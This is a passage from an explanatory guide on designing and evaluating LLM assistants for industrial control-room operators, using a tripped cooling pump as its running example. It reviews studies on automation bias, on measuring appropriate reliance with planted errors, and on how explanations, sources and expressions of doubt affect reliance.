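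The managers in the larger experiment were no more willing to act on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard alone. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could verify its output with another tool. The managers were only saying what they intended to do, and people under pressure may behave differently.

For the pump, the findings suggest using the assistant to look up the start conditions and a display to investigate why the pump tripped, since the investigation involves comparing many readings as they change. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, although they did not test a combination. For example, an assistant could report the valve's position and highlight the valve on the plant diagram, where the operator would also see the inlet pressure. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) proposes a similar combination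 for commands in control rooms. Before acting, the assistant states how it has understood the request, highlights the intended action on the display and waits for the operator to confirm. Highlighting would also help with questions, since an operator who sees the wrong pump highlighted knows immediately that the answer is about the wrong pump.

### Guidance that adapts to mental load

An operator under strain may have trouble putting a question into words. In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a system that offers guidance without waiting for a question and adapts it to the pilot's mental load. Light sensors under a virtual-reality headset measure changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Software uses these measurements to classify the load on working memory, attention and perception as too low, about right or too high. A small LLM, Phi-3, then selects how much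 detail to add and whether to present the next step as text, as speech or through a virtual hand that points at the right control.

Eight licensed pilots each worked through part of a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist three times in a simulated cockpit. They had the checklist alone, guidance in a randomly chosen form, or adapted guidance. In both guided conditions, a prompt appeared after ten seconds without a new correct step.

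With adapted guidance, the sensors classified the pilots' working memory load as about right more often than in either other condition. Attention did not change. For perception, adapted guidance did better than the checklist alone but worse than random guidance. Wen and colleagues found that the LLM repeatedly confused perception with attention. The abstract reports shorter completion times, but the differences were not statistically significant. The pilots made about one and a half times as many errors with adapted guidance as with the checklist alone, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the prompts made them complacent.

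A sample of eight pilots is good for finding common problems. A problem that affects one pilot in four has a 90% chance of affecting at least one of the eight, compared with only 15% for a problem that affects one in 50. The trial did find a common flaw. One pilot reported that after a mistake, the system showed what to do next but not which step to go back to.

Eight people are too few to estimate the size of an effect among pilots in general, especially as only one flew Black Hawks. Repeating the checklist gave more measurements, but of the same eight people. The increase in errors could therefore be partly due to chance, although it deserves attention because the researchers had expected the opposite. It also suggests that the operator's mental state alone is not enough to judge an assistant by, since the pilots' working memory was in a better state while their work got worse. The team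 also interviewed two experienced Black Hawk pilots, who saw the system as a training aid and did not think experienced crews would use it in normal operations.

### A poor answer and a good one

Suppose the plant's two cooling pumps are called 2A and 2B. Pump 2A has tripped, and its discharge valve is still open. The operator asks whether they may start the standby pump. A poor answer might read:

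> Yes, you can start the standby pump. Standby pumps are designed to take over when the running pump trips, and starting it promptly will help keep temperatures under control. The discharge valve is shut and flow is currently 12. As always, follow site procedures and make sure that all conditions are met before you begin.

A good answer to the same question would be:

> Before starting pump 2B, confirm that the discharge valve of pump 2A is shut.
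>
> Source: cooling pump procedure, revision 5 (in force), step 3.
>
> Pump 2A discharge valve: OPEN at 03:04:10.
>
> Flow to equipment: 12 litres per second at 03:04:09.
>
> Open defect notes on pump 2B: none.
>
> This reply assumes that 2A is the pump that tripped.
>
> The assistant does not advise on starting. Contact the shift supervisor.

The poor answer opens with permission, and an operator in a hurry may stop reading there. The most important line should therefore come first. Under the plant's rulings, the assistant may not answer this question with yes or no, so that line is the condition that must hold before anyone starts the pump.

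A good answer from the assistant includes the procedure, step and revision, rather than just "Follow site procedures", which gives the operator nothing to check. A colleague can then find the same line in the controlled paper copy and notice if the revision is out of date.

As worded, the poor answer's statement about the valve could be an old reading of pump 2A's valve or a current reading of pump 2B's. Readings in a conversation also need a time because a chat reply, unlike a display, does not refresh its values. Twenty minutes later the window will still show "the discharge valve is shut", even if the valve has since opened. The software should therefore visibly mark each reading once it passes its permitted age. A flow of "12" needs a unit because it could mean litres per second or per cent of normal flow, and the operator would react very differently to the two.

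The poor answer gives permission, then mentions conditions three sentences later without naming them. Each condition belongs in the same sentence as the instruction it limits, preferably before it, because people may start acting as soon as they read what to do. If a procedure has several conditions, the reply can show the current reading beside each one.

In the good answer, the assistant also names the pump it assumes has tripped. That is enough when only one pump alarm is active. If an oil pump has tripped as well, "the standby pump" could mean either machine, and the assistant should ask, "Cooling pump 2B or oil pump 4B?" The operator can answer a question with two named choices by pressing a button, whereas "Could you clarify your request?" makes them retype the request. Every such question takes a few seconds, so the assistant should ask only when the possible meanings lead to different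 answers.

Following these rules doesn't make a reply's content correct. A reply based on revision 4 would look just as tidy, and might look more official than a chatty paragraph. The rules also rest more on reasoning about how people read under pressure than on experiments, but a plant can test them cheaply in its training simulator. Instructors can show each version to a different group of operators for five seconds, then ask what has to be true before the pump starts.

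### Speaking and listening

Speech lets an operator ask a question while their hands are busy and their eyes are on the panel. *Assessment of a large language model based digital intelligent assistant*, by Colabianchi, Costantino and Sabetta, compares a voice-only assistant with a paper manual. In December 2023, thirty students assembled boxes and filled them with screws and nails, half using the assistant and half using the manual. The assistant used GPT-4 Turbo and kept its replies to two sentences.

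Students who used the assistant reported less mental demand than those with the manual and about half as much time pressure. But they took longer, an average of 8.7 minutes for two boxes against 6.4, mostly because of the time the system spent listening and preparing its replies. They produced 11 defects, six from the assistant's wrong answers and five from their own mistakes, while the students with the manual produced 19. The assistant thus prevented most human errors but added some of its own. That is worthwhile when an error means a badly packed box, but in a plant it would depend on which errors the assistant adds.

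Some of the wrong answers would be hard to catch by ear, because a listener has to rely on memory and can't reread the reply to notice a gap. When asked how many nails to insert and where, the assistant gave the right number but said to put one in each corner, although all four belonged in the same compartment. When asked which label to attach, it once explained where to put the label but left out the code that identified it.

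Speech is also slow. At about 150 words a minute, the good answer about the pump would take nearly half a minute to hear, and the operator could not skip to the valve position. It makes more sense for the assistant to speak the first line and the valve position and show the whole reply on a screen.

The students' assistant recognised speech well. It got at least one word wrong in 62 of 286 questions, but only three of those led to an inaccurate reply. Colabianchi and colleagues ran the experiment in a quiet room, however, and they point out that a factory may be different. The usual measure of recognition is the word error rate,

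(S + D + I) / (S + D + C),

where *S* is the number of words the software replaced with others, *D* the number it missed, *I* the number it inserted and *C* the number it got right. The rate gives every word the same weight. If the operator asks "Is the discharge valve on pump 2A shut?" and the software hears "2B", one word in eight is wrong, a rate of 12.5%. Missing the word "the" gives the same rate and does no harm. A plant should therefore count errors in equipment names, numbers and the word "not" separately, with the machines running and with operators who have different accents. The assistant should also show the equipment name it heard before it answers.

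Background noise may be a solvable problem. CORDIS's *Speech recognition and AI help take the pressure off aircrew* describes a European project that built a spoken assistant for cockpits. The assistant uses microphones in the pilot's headset and around the cockpit, and speech recognition trained on aviation terms. The project reports showing that the assistant is feasible in very high cockpit noise. That claim is modest, and a plant would still need to know how often the software mishears a pump number.

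Even with perfect speech recognition, a voice assistant would often compete with other sounds the operator needs to hear. The aviation news service The Air Current points out that flight crews have to listen constantly for their own call sign on a congested and often unclear radio channel while they carry out critical tasks. Control room operators have to listen to telephones, colleagues and alarms. A spoken reply can mask something more important, and a colleague who overhears part of it may take it for an order. Speech therefore suits a technician working alone at a valve with a headset better than operators in a crowded control room during an upset. If a plant does allow speech in the control room, a push-to-talk button keeps the assistant from responding to other people's conversations.

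### When an alarm arrives in mid-answer

Suppose the assistant is reading out the start condition when another alarm sounds, for low pressure in the inlet pipe. The assistant should stop speaking immediately, because the operator can't follow two messages at once and the alarm is meant to signal something that needs a response.

Stopping a spoken reply partway can be worse than giving no reply. If the reply is "Start pump 2B once the discharge valve of pump 2A is shut" and an alarm cuts it off after three words, the operator hears the instruction without its condition. If the reply begins "Before starting pump 2B", the same interruption does no harm. Text can also break off partway, since many chatbots display a reply word by word as they generate it. An assistant for operators should display text only once the whole reply is ready.

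The assistant should not automatically resume an interrupted answer when the alarm stops. Low inlet pressure could also trip the standby pump, so the answer may no longer apply. The software should mark it as out of date, fetch the readings again and check whether the rulings still allow an answer. A line such as "Reply interrupted at 03:05 by low inlet pressure alarm" lets the operator return to the question with one press or ignore it.

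In a serious upset, alarms may arrive every few seconds, and an assistant that stopped speaking for each one would never finish a reply. Most plants already rank their alarms by priority, so the assistant can stop speaking only for high-priority alarms. When these come in quick succession, it should answer only in text, in a window that can't cover the alarm list.

Instructors can rehearse this in a simulator by triggering an alarm at a random point in the assistant's reply. They should record whether operators respond to the alarm as quickly as they do without an assistant, and whether anyone later acts on the answer from before the alarm.

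## Measuring whether operators rely on it appropriately

A clearly worded answer is as easy to follow when it is wrong as when it is right. The plant therefore has to measure what operators do with the assistant's answers, including the wrong ones, before the assistant goes into use. Asking operators how much they trust the assistant would be easier, but it would measure their stated trust rather than their behavior.

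### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, so an operator who starts the standby pump because of the assistant's reply has relied on it, regardless of how much trust they report on a questionnaire.

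Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system and still not use it, because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Operators may also follow an assistant they doubt because there is nobody else to ask at three in the morning.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Lee and See give examples of both from older automation. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

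Reliance can change while trust ratings stay nearly the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system. For half of them, the system also highlighted the words its advice was based on. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, these people switched to the advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. Average trust ratings were 4.40 out of 7 with the highlighting and 4.45 without it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

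### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and disregard evidence against it. If the assistant reports that the discharge valve is shut while the panel shows it open, an operator with this bias starts the pump without looking at the panel, or looks and assumes the panel is wrong. The bias can also lead people to miss what the assistant leaves out, such as a defect note about the standby pump's hot bearing.

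*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that measured the bias directly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

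The bias also affects routine care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs.

A questionnaire is unlikely to reveal over-reliance, because people who have followed wrong advice usually don't know it was wrong. A radiologist who accepted a wrong suggestion remembers agreeing with the software. Testers need to know which advice was wrong and observe how people responded to it.

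### A test with planted errors

A plant can run such a test in its training simulator:

1. The instructor pauses the scenario at a decision point, and the operator records a decision, such as starting pump 2B, waiting, or calling the shift supervisor.
2. The operator reads the assistant's reply and may ask follow-up questions.
3. The operator records a final decision.
4. After the session, the instructor explains which replies were wrong.

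The instructors plant errors in some of the replies. These errors should resemble the assistant's real faults, such as start conditions from revision 4, a missing valve condition, or a reading from the wrong pump. The instructors also have to prepare for follow-up questions, so that the assistant doesn't correct a planted error when somebody asks about it.

Recording the first decision separates the effect of the advice from what the operator already knew. If the operator makes the right decision after right advice, they may have followed the advice or may have known the answer all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. They calculate two measures from the rest, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

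RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases in which the person kept their own right answer / all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose an operator is initially wrong in four cases where the assistant is right, and switches to the assistant's answer in three of them. Their relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 0.75. If they are initially right in five cases where the assistant is wrong, and keep their answer in two, their relative self-reliance (RSR) is 0.4. The plant needs both figures, because an operator who always accepts the assistant's answer has a RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and one who always ignores it has a RAIR of 0 but an RSR of 1.

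Simpler measures, such as the agreement fraction, can mislead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines this fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's advice. A high value is good only if the advice was right.

Estimating RSR takes many planted errors. For a margin of about ten percentage points either way at 95% confidence, the plant needs roughly 96 cases in which the operator's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. If operators' first answers are right 80% of the time, that takes 120 wrong replies from the assistant, or six for each of 20 operators. The number actually needed is higher, because decisions by the same operator tend to be similar.

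Needing so many errors makes the test less realistic. If only one reply in 20 were wrong, each operator would have to work through 120 scenarios to see six errors. Researchers therefore plant errors more often, for example in half of the hotel reviews. But operators who see a wrong answer in every second or third scenario will probably become wary, and so look more careful in the test than they would be with an assistant that is wrong once a month. Starting with a run of right answers, as in the mammogram experiment, reduces this problem.

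Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people who record a first decision may cling to it, and that many real decisions do not include this step. An operator who asks the assistant whether they may start a pump often hasn't decided yet. Having to commit to an answer first may therefore make operators rely less on the assistant in the test than they would on shift.

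### The drone-intrusion study

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) reported a test of this kind that included a conversational assistant. A detection program had examined network and flight data from drones for signs of a cyberattack. Fifty-seven participants each reviewed the same 20 alerts and judged whether the program's verdicts were right. The researchers had chosen the alerts so that 14 verdicts were right and six were wrong. Some wrong verdicts had high confidence scores and some right ones had low scores, so participants could not rely on the scores alone.

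The participants were divided evenly into three groups. The first saw only the verdict. The second also had a dashboard explaining it, for example by showing which measurements had counted most. The third could ask an LLM, Llama 3.1, about the same explanations. As with PRO-AID, a separate program made the diagnosis and the language model only explained it.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversational assistant |
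|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Participants with the conversational assistant kept their own right answer in only 11% of the cases where the program was wrong. They were more accurate than the group without explanations, but accepting all the program's verdicts would have given an accuracy of 0.70, so their own judgement added almost nothing. Trust ratings would not have revealed a problem, since they averaged 4.23 for the assistant and 4.20 for the dashboard.

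If every decision was a simple yes or no to the verdict, the agreement and accuracy figures imply that explanations raised accuracy by making people accept more right verdicts, but did not help them find the wrong ones. On average, people rejected about 3.4 of the 14 right verdicts without explanations and only about one with either kind of explanation. They accepted about 4.2 of the six wrong verdicts without explanations, 4.2 with the dashboard and 4.8 with the assistant. The gap in wrong verdicts accepted is much smaller than the gap in RSR, which counts only the cases where people had first been right.

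Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the three groups differ overall but did not compare the two interfaces directly. Based on the published averages and spreads, with 19 people per group, the difference in RSR between the dashboard and the assistant is about 1.5 times its standard error, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the assistant and the verdict alone is about 3.7 times its standard error. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people given a conversational explanation are less likely to keep their own correct answers than people given no explanation, but only weak evidence that conversation is worse than a dashboard.

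The published significance levels are also too optimistic. The test statistic for RSR is given as 38.26, but the published averages and spreads for 57 people would produce about 10. The analysis may have treated several results from each person as if they came from different people. The overall difference would probably survive a correction.

Participants needed experience with AI or machine learning, but Nguyen and colleagues do not describe them as working operators. The participants also audited past alerts while no drone was flying. Someone who runs the same equipment every day might defend a correct answer more firmly, or might abandon it sooner under time pressure.

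### What better reliance is worth

A simple model shows how RAIR and RSR affect the quality of decisions. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the assistant is right, and *h* the share in which the operator is right before seeing the advice. Suppose that their errors are independent, and that operators keep their answer when the assistant agrees with it. If both are wrong, the final decision is wrong too. The share of right final decisions is then

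p × [h + (1 − h) × RAIR] + (1 − p) × h × RSR.

The first part covers right advice, where the operator was already right or switched. The second covers wrong advice that the operator turned down. With *p* = 0.9, *h* = 0.8, a RAIR of 0.5 and the lowest RSR from the drone study, this gives

0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.11 ≈ 0.819,

or 81.9%, hardly better than the operator's 80% without help. With an RSR of 0.57, it rises to 85.6%. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions.

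| Use of the advice | Right decisions | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer against right advice | Both wrong from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR 0.5, RSR 0.11 | 819 | 71 | 90 | 20 |
| RAIR 0.5, RSR 0.57 | 856 | 34 | 90 | 20 |
| Accepts everything | 900 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Tells right from wrong every time | 980 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

An operator who accepts all the advice gets 90% right, more than in either of the first two rows. Schemmer and colleagues concede that if an AI system is better than the person on average and its errors follow no detectable pattern, always accepting its advice gives the best performance. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that in yes-or-no decisions, a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong cannot be expected to do better than the AI alone. They also show that when an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who overrides more than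 one in five of its recommendations can't beat it, however well they choose which ones to override.

But counting right decisions treats every error as equally bad. Suppose rejecting right advice loses some time, while accepting wrong advice may lead an operator to start a pump against an open valve. The operator who accepts everything makes 90 fewer errors of the first kind than the operator whose RSR is 0.57, but 46 more of the second. Accepting everything is therefore worse if following wrong advice does, on average, more than about twice as much harm as rejecting right advice (90/46 ≈ 2).

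A few severe errors are enough to reach that average. If one wrong answer in 50 leads to damage 100 times as costly as a delay, and the other 49 only cause a delay, the average cost is

(49 × 1 + 1 × 100) / 50 ≈ 3 delays.

Accepting everything would then do more harm than the operator with an RSR of 0.57, although it gives more right answers.

Rejecting the assistant's advice can also be the dangerous choice, as when it correctly warns that the valve is open and the operator insists that it is shut. The plant should therefore sort its planted errors by consequence and calculate RSR separately for the severe ones. It should also calculate RAIR separately for warnings that operators must not ignore.

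An unusual fault is likely to confuse both the operator and the assistant, so both will be wrong in more cases than the convenient assumption of independent errors implies. When both are wrong, taking more care over whether to accept or reject the advice will not help.

### Trials with doctors

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople. There is little evidence on plant staff. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) noted in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a literature review published by Idaho National Laboratory, that research on trust in LLMs had yet to address the particular risks of running a nuclear plant. Several trials with professionals come from medicine.

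In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report an experiment they ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

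Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did harm only in the other three cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably greater among those who read the wrong advice. The physicians could choose not to read the recommendations and had been trained to question them, but this did not prevent the loss.

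The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether a flawed assistant is worse than having no assistant. It also compared groups with each other rather than participants' first and final decisions, so it doesn't provide an RSR.

In 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a second trial, with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Three of the six recommendations again contained serious planted errors. Physicians who also saw ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, so the harm from wrong advice depends partly on how the advice is presented.

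*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured the effect of an assistant's errors in a Spanish simulation. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. In about half, the assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it still produced suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

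When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 38.8% of consultations where the suggestion was generated in the background but not shown, and in 55.8% where it was shown. The first figure estimates how often doctors would have made the same mistake by themselves, so the second figure alone would greatly overstate the assistant's influence. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the trial suggests over-reliance but does not establish it.

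The same assistant helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their three suggestions in 74.6% of consultations with the display and 62.3% without it. But they had no reference works in either condition, which made it easier for the assistant to help. One of the researchers is also affiliated with the assistant's maker, Medsys AI.

A plant could use the background method in its simulator. The assistant would run in every session but hide its replies from operators in half of them, and instructors would compare how often operators make the same mistakes as the assistant with and without seeing its replies. This avoids the main drawback of the earlier procedure because nobody has to pause the scenario or record a first decision.

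### Signs of over-reliance in how people work

All these tests judge people by their final decisions. In a long conversation, the mistake may have happened several questions earlier, and on a real shift nobody may know the right answer until later. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in the interaction itself.

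In one study, researchers asked 77 people from two universities to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen using GPT-4. They had instructed the model to include false details and to defend them if users asked. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. Software then divided the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance by the share of the false details left in a person's finished work, and for the ranking, by how much worse people did with the model than without it.

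Liu and colleagues describe five patterns. The last column is a guess at what might correspond to each of them in a control room.

| Pattern | Over-reliance | Possible equivalent with the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Copying whole paragraphs five or six times a minute, without editing them | High | Acting within seconds of the reply, without opening the source |
| Reading the task carefully before turning to the model | Low | Looking at the panel and alarm list before asking |
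| Going back to the model for every item | High | Asking the assistant to settle each small decision |
| Moving roughly through the page and pasting long passages at the end | High | Skimming the cited procedure without stopping at the conditions |
| Hesitating, asking the model, then accepting its answer | High | Asking "Are you sure?" and going ahead on the reply |

The last pattern matters most for a conversational assistant, because asking a follow-up question looks like checking the answer. But the assistant can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer, and the operator has still consulted only one source. A supervisor who sees probing questions in the log should not conclude that the operator verified the answer.

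The evidence for these signs is preliminary. Each pattern appeared in only one or two of the three tasks, and the hesitation pattern is based on nine people. In the everyday computer tasks the participants did, going back to the model for every item suggests that a person has stopped thinking. But an operator who returns to a procedure before every step may be working as the plant requires.

Speed is also an ambiguous sign, because an operator who knows the valve condition by heart may act within seconds of a correct reply. Opening revision 5 is ambiguous as well, since the operator may not read it. The plant can find out which signs are informative by recording them during the tests with planted errors and checking whether operators who show them also have a low RSR.

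## Helping operators notice wrong answers

If operators follow the assistant's mistakes in the tests with planted errors, the plant can change how the assistant presents its answers, train the operators, or let them ask it fewer questions. The best-known experiments on presentation used laypeople and simulated AI, so their results need to be checked against later studies with LLMs and professionals.

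### Making people think before they accept

An operator who reads "the discharge valve is shut" before thinking about the valve has nothing to compare the statement with. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer, as a checklist does in medicine or aviation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. In their online experiment, 199 people viewed photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions and recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some rounds, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or press a button to see the suggestion.

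When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 48% of cases with a forcing step and 64% without one. They found the right ingredient in 27% of cases with a step and 8% without. People who had no AI found it in 49% of cases, so the steps reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. None of the three steps was clearly better than the others.

Over all the questions, the forcing steps made no difference (57% right with them, 56% without). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these totals imply that people with a forcing step did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right. They also found the system more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

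Later results are mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with an LLM, clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than those with conventional resources, and those who got it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The trial's main score averages over right and wrong advice, so deciding before seeing the model's opinion may still have helped when the model was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

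What people are asked to do during a pause may matter more than the pause itself. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system first set out a plan. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load. But participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, and doing both may have been worse than doing one.

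For the pump, the software could ask, "What does this reply take for granted?" The operator would have to think about which pump tripped, which revision is in force and whether the valve reading is right. That is a better use of 30 seconds than watching a progress bar, although participants in the writing experiment were not dealing with a plant that was warming up. Professionals are also likely to object to the time such measures take, as the title of a study of ophthalmologists' views on them suggests: *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023). A plant should therefore use forced steps only for the few questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

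### Explanations that are quicker to check than the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In five studies with 731 participants, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. Sometimes it also highlighted its path, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

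The highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, because following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. It made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Describing the path in words ("left, left, up") was no better than giving no explanation. Higher pay for right answers also made people check more.

An LLM usually explains itself in prose, which is closer to the path described in words. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of such explanations on 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with the help of replies from a fictional model. Half the replies were wrong.

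| Reply contained | People right when the model was right | People right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Similarly, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased model output greatly reduced the benefit of assistance for physicians, and that additional step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. These results fit the maze experiments, since a fluent explanation rarely makes an answer quicker to check.

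In the control room, the equivalent of the highlighted path is the valve's current position shown next to the condition it has to meet. A paragraph about the dangers of reverse flow may be true, but it doesn't help the operator check the valve. Even the best highlighting only helps people check what the reply contains, so it can't help if the reply leaves out the valve condition.

### Sources and visible contradictions

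In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which explanations did not do. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. People spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. When the model was wrong, they reached the right answer in 37% of cases if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. The sources were also real and mostly accurate.

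Adding an explanation to the sources helped when the model was right (by 6.5 points) and hurt when it was wrong (by 8.7 points). If an assistant is right 90% of the time and these differences carry over, the explanation brings

0.9 × 6.5 ≈ 5.9 more right decisions per 100 questions

and costs

0.1 × 8.7 ≈ 0.9.

Leaving it out is then worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is probably not true for a question about the weather at another plant, but it may well be true for one about the start conditions, which supports the "answer with source only" ruling.

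Participants also did better when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, as three of the 12 did. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants got the question right in 30% of these cases, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions were easy to check because the evidence was in the reply itself. Software can look for such conflicts and highlight them, for instance when the reply describes the valve as shut and the attached reading shows it open, but it will find none in a reply based entirely on revision 4.

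Citations can fail to prevent errors even when people check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an LLM's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the LLM's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

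When the physician had been right and the model wrong, physicians who saw no support for the model's answer in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the second group may have faced more confusing questions. Still, the physicians in that group had combined two remedies, deciding first and then looking at the sources, and they gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases. Revision 4 would mislead an operator in the same way, because it does support the wrong reply.

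### Wording the assistant's doubt

An assistant that expresses doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong helps operators see which ones to check. Its wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 100% of the time when it began "I know it's". They did so 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident", though few speakers would intend a difference between the two.

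*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on expressions of doubt in an LLM's answers. The 404 participants answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with an AI search tool that was right half the time. People with the tool got 64% right when it expressed no doubt, and 73% when half its replies began with words such as "I'm not sure, but". A more impersonal phrase, such as "It's unclear, but", had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Participants without the tool got 74%, so expressing doubt reduced the errors caused by a poor tool but didn't make it useful. The first-person wording also made people less willing to use the tool.

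Warren and colleagues' own experiment had 5,151 participants, each of whom rated one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Labels for confidence or sources slightly changed how much people trusted the answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether it was right. The experiment measured opinions, not decisions, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. In separate interviews, people disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so nobody needed to check it again.

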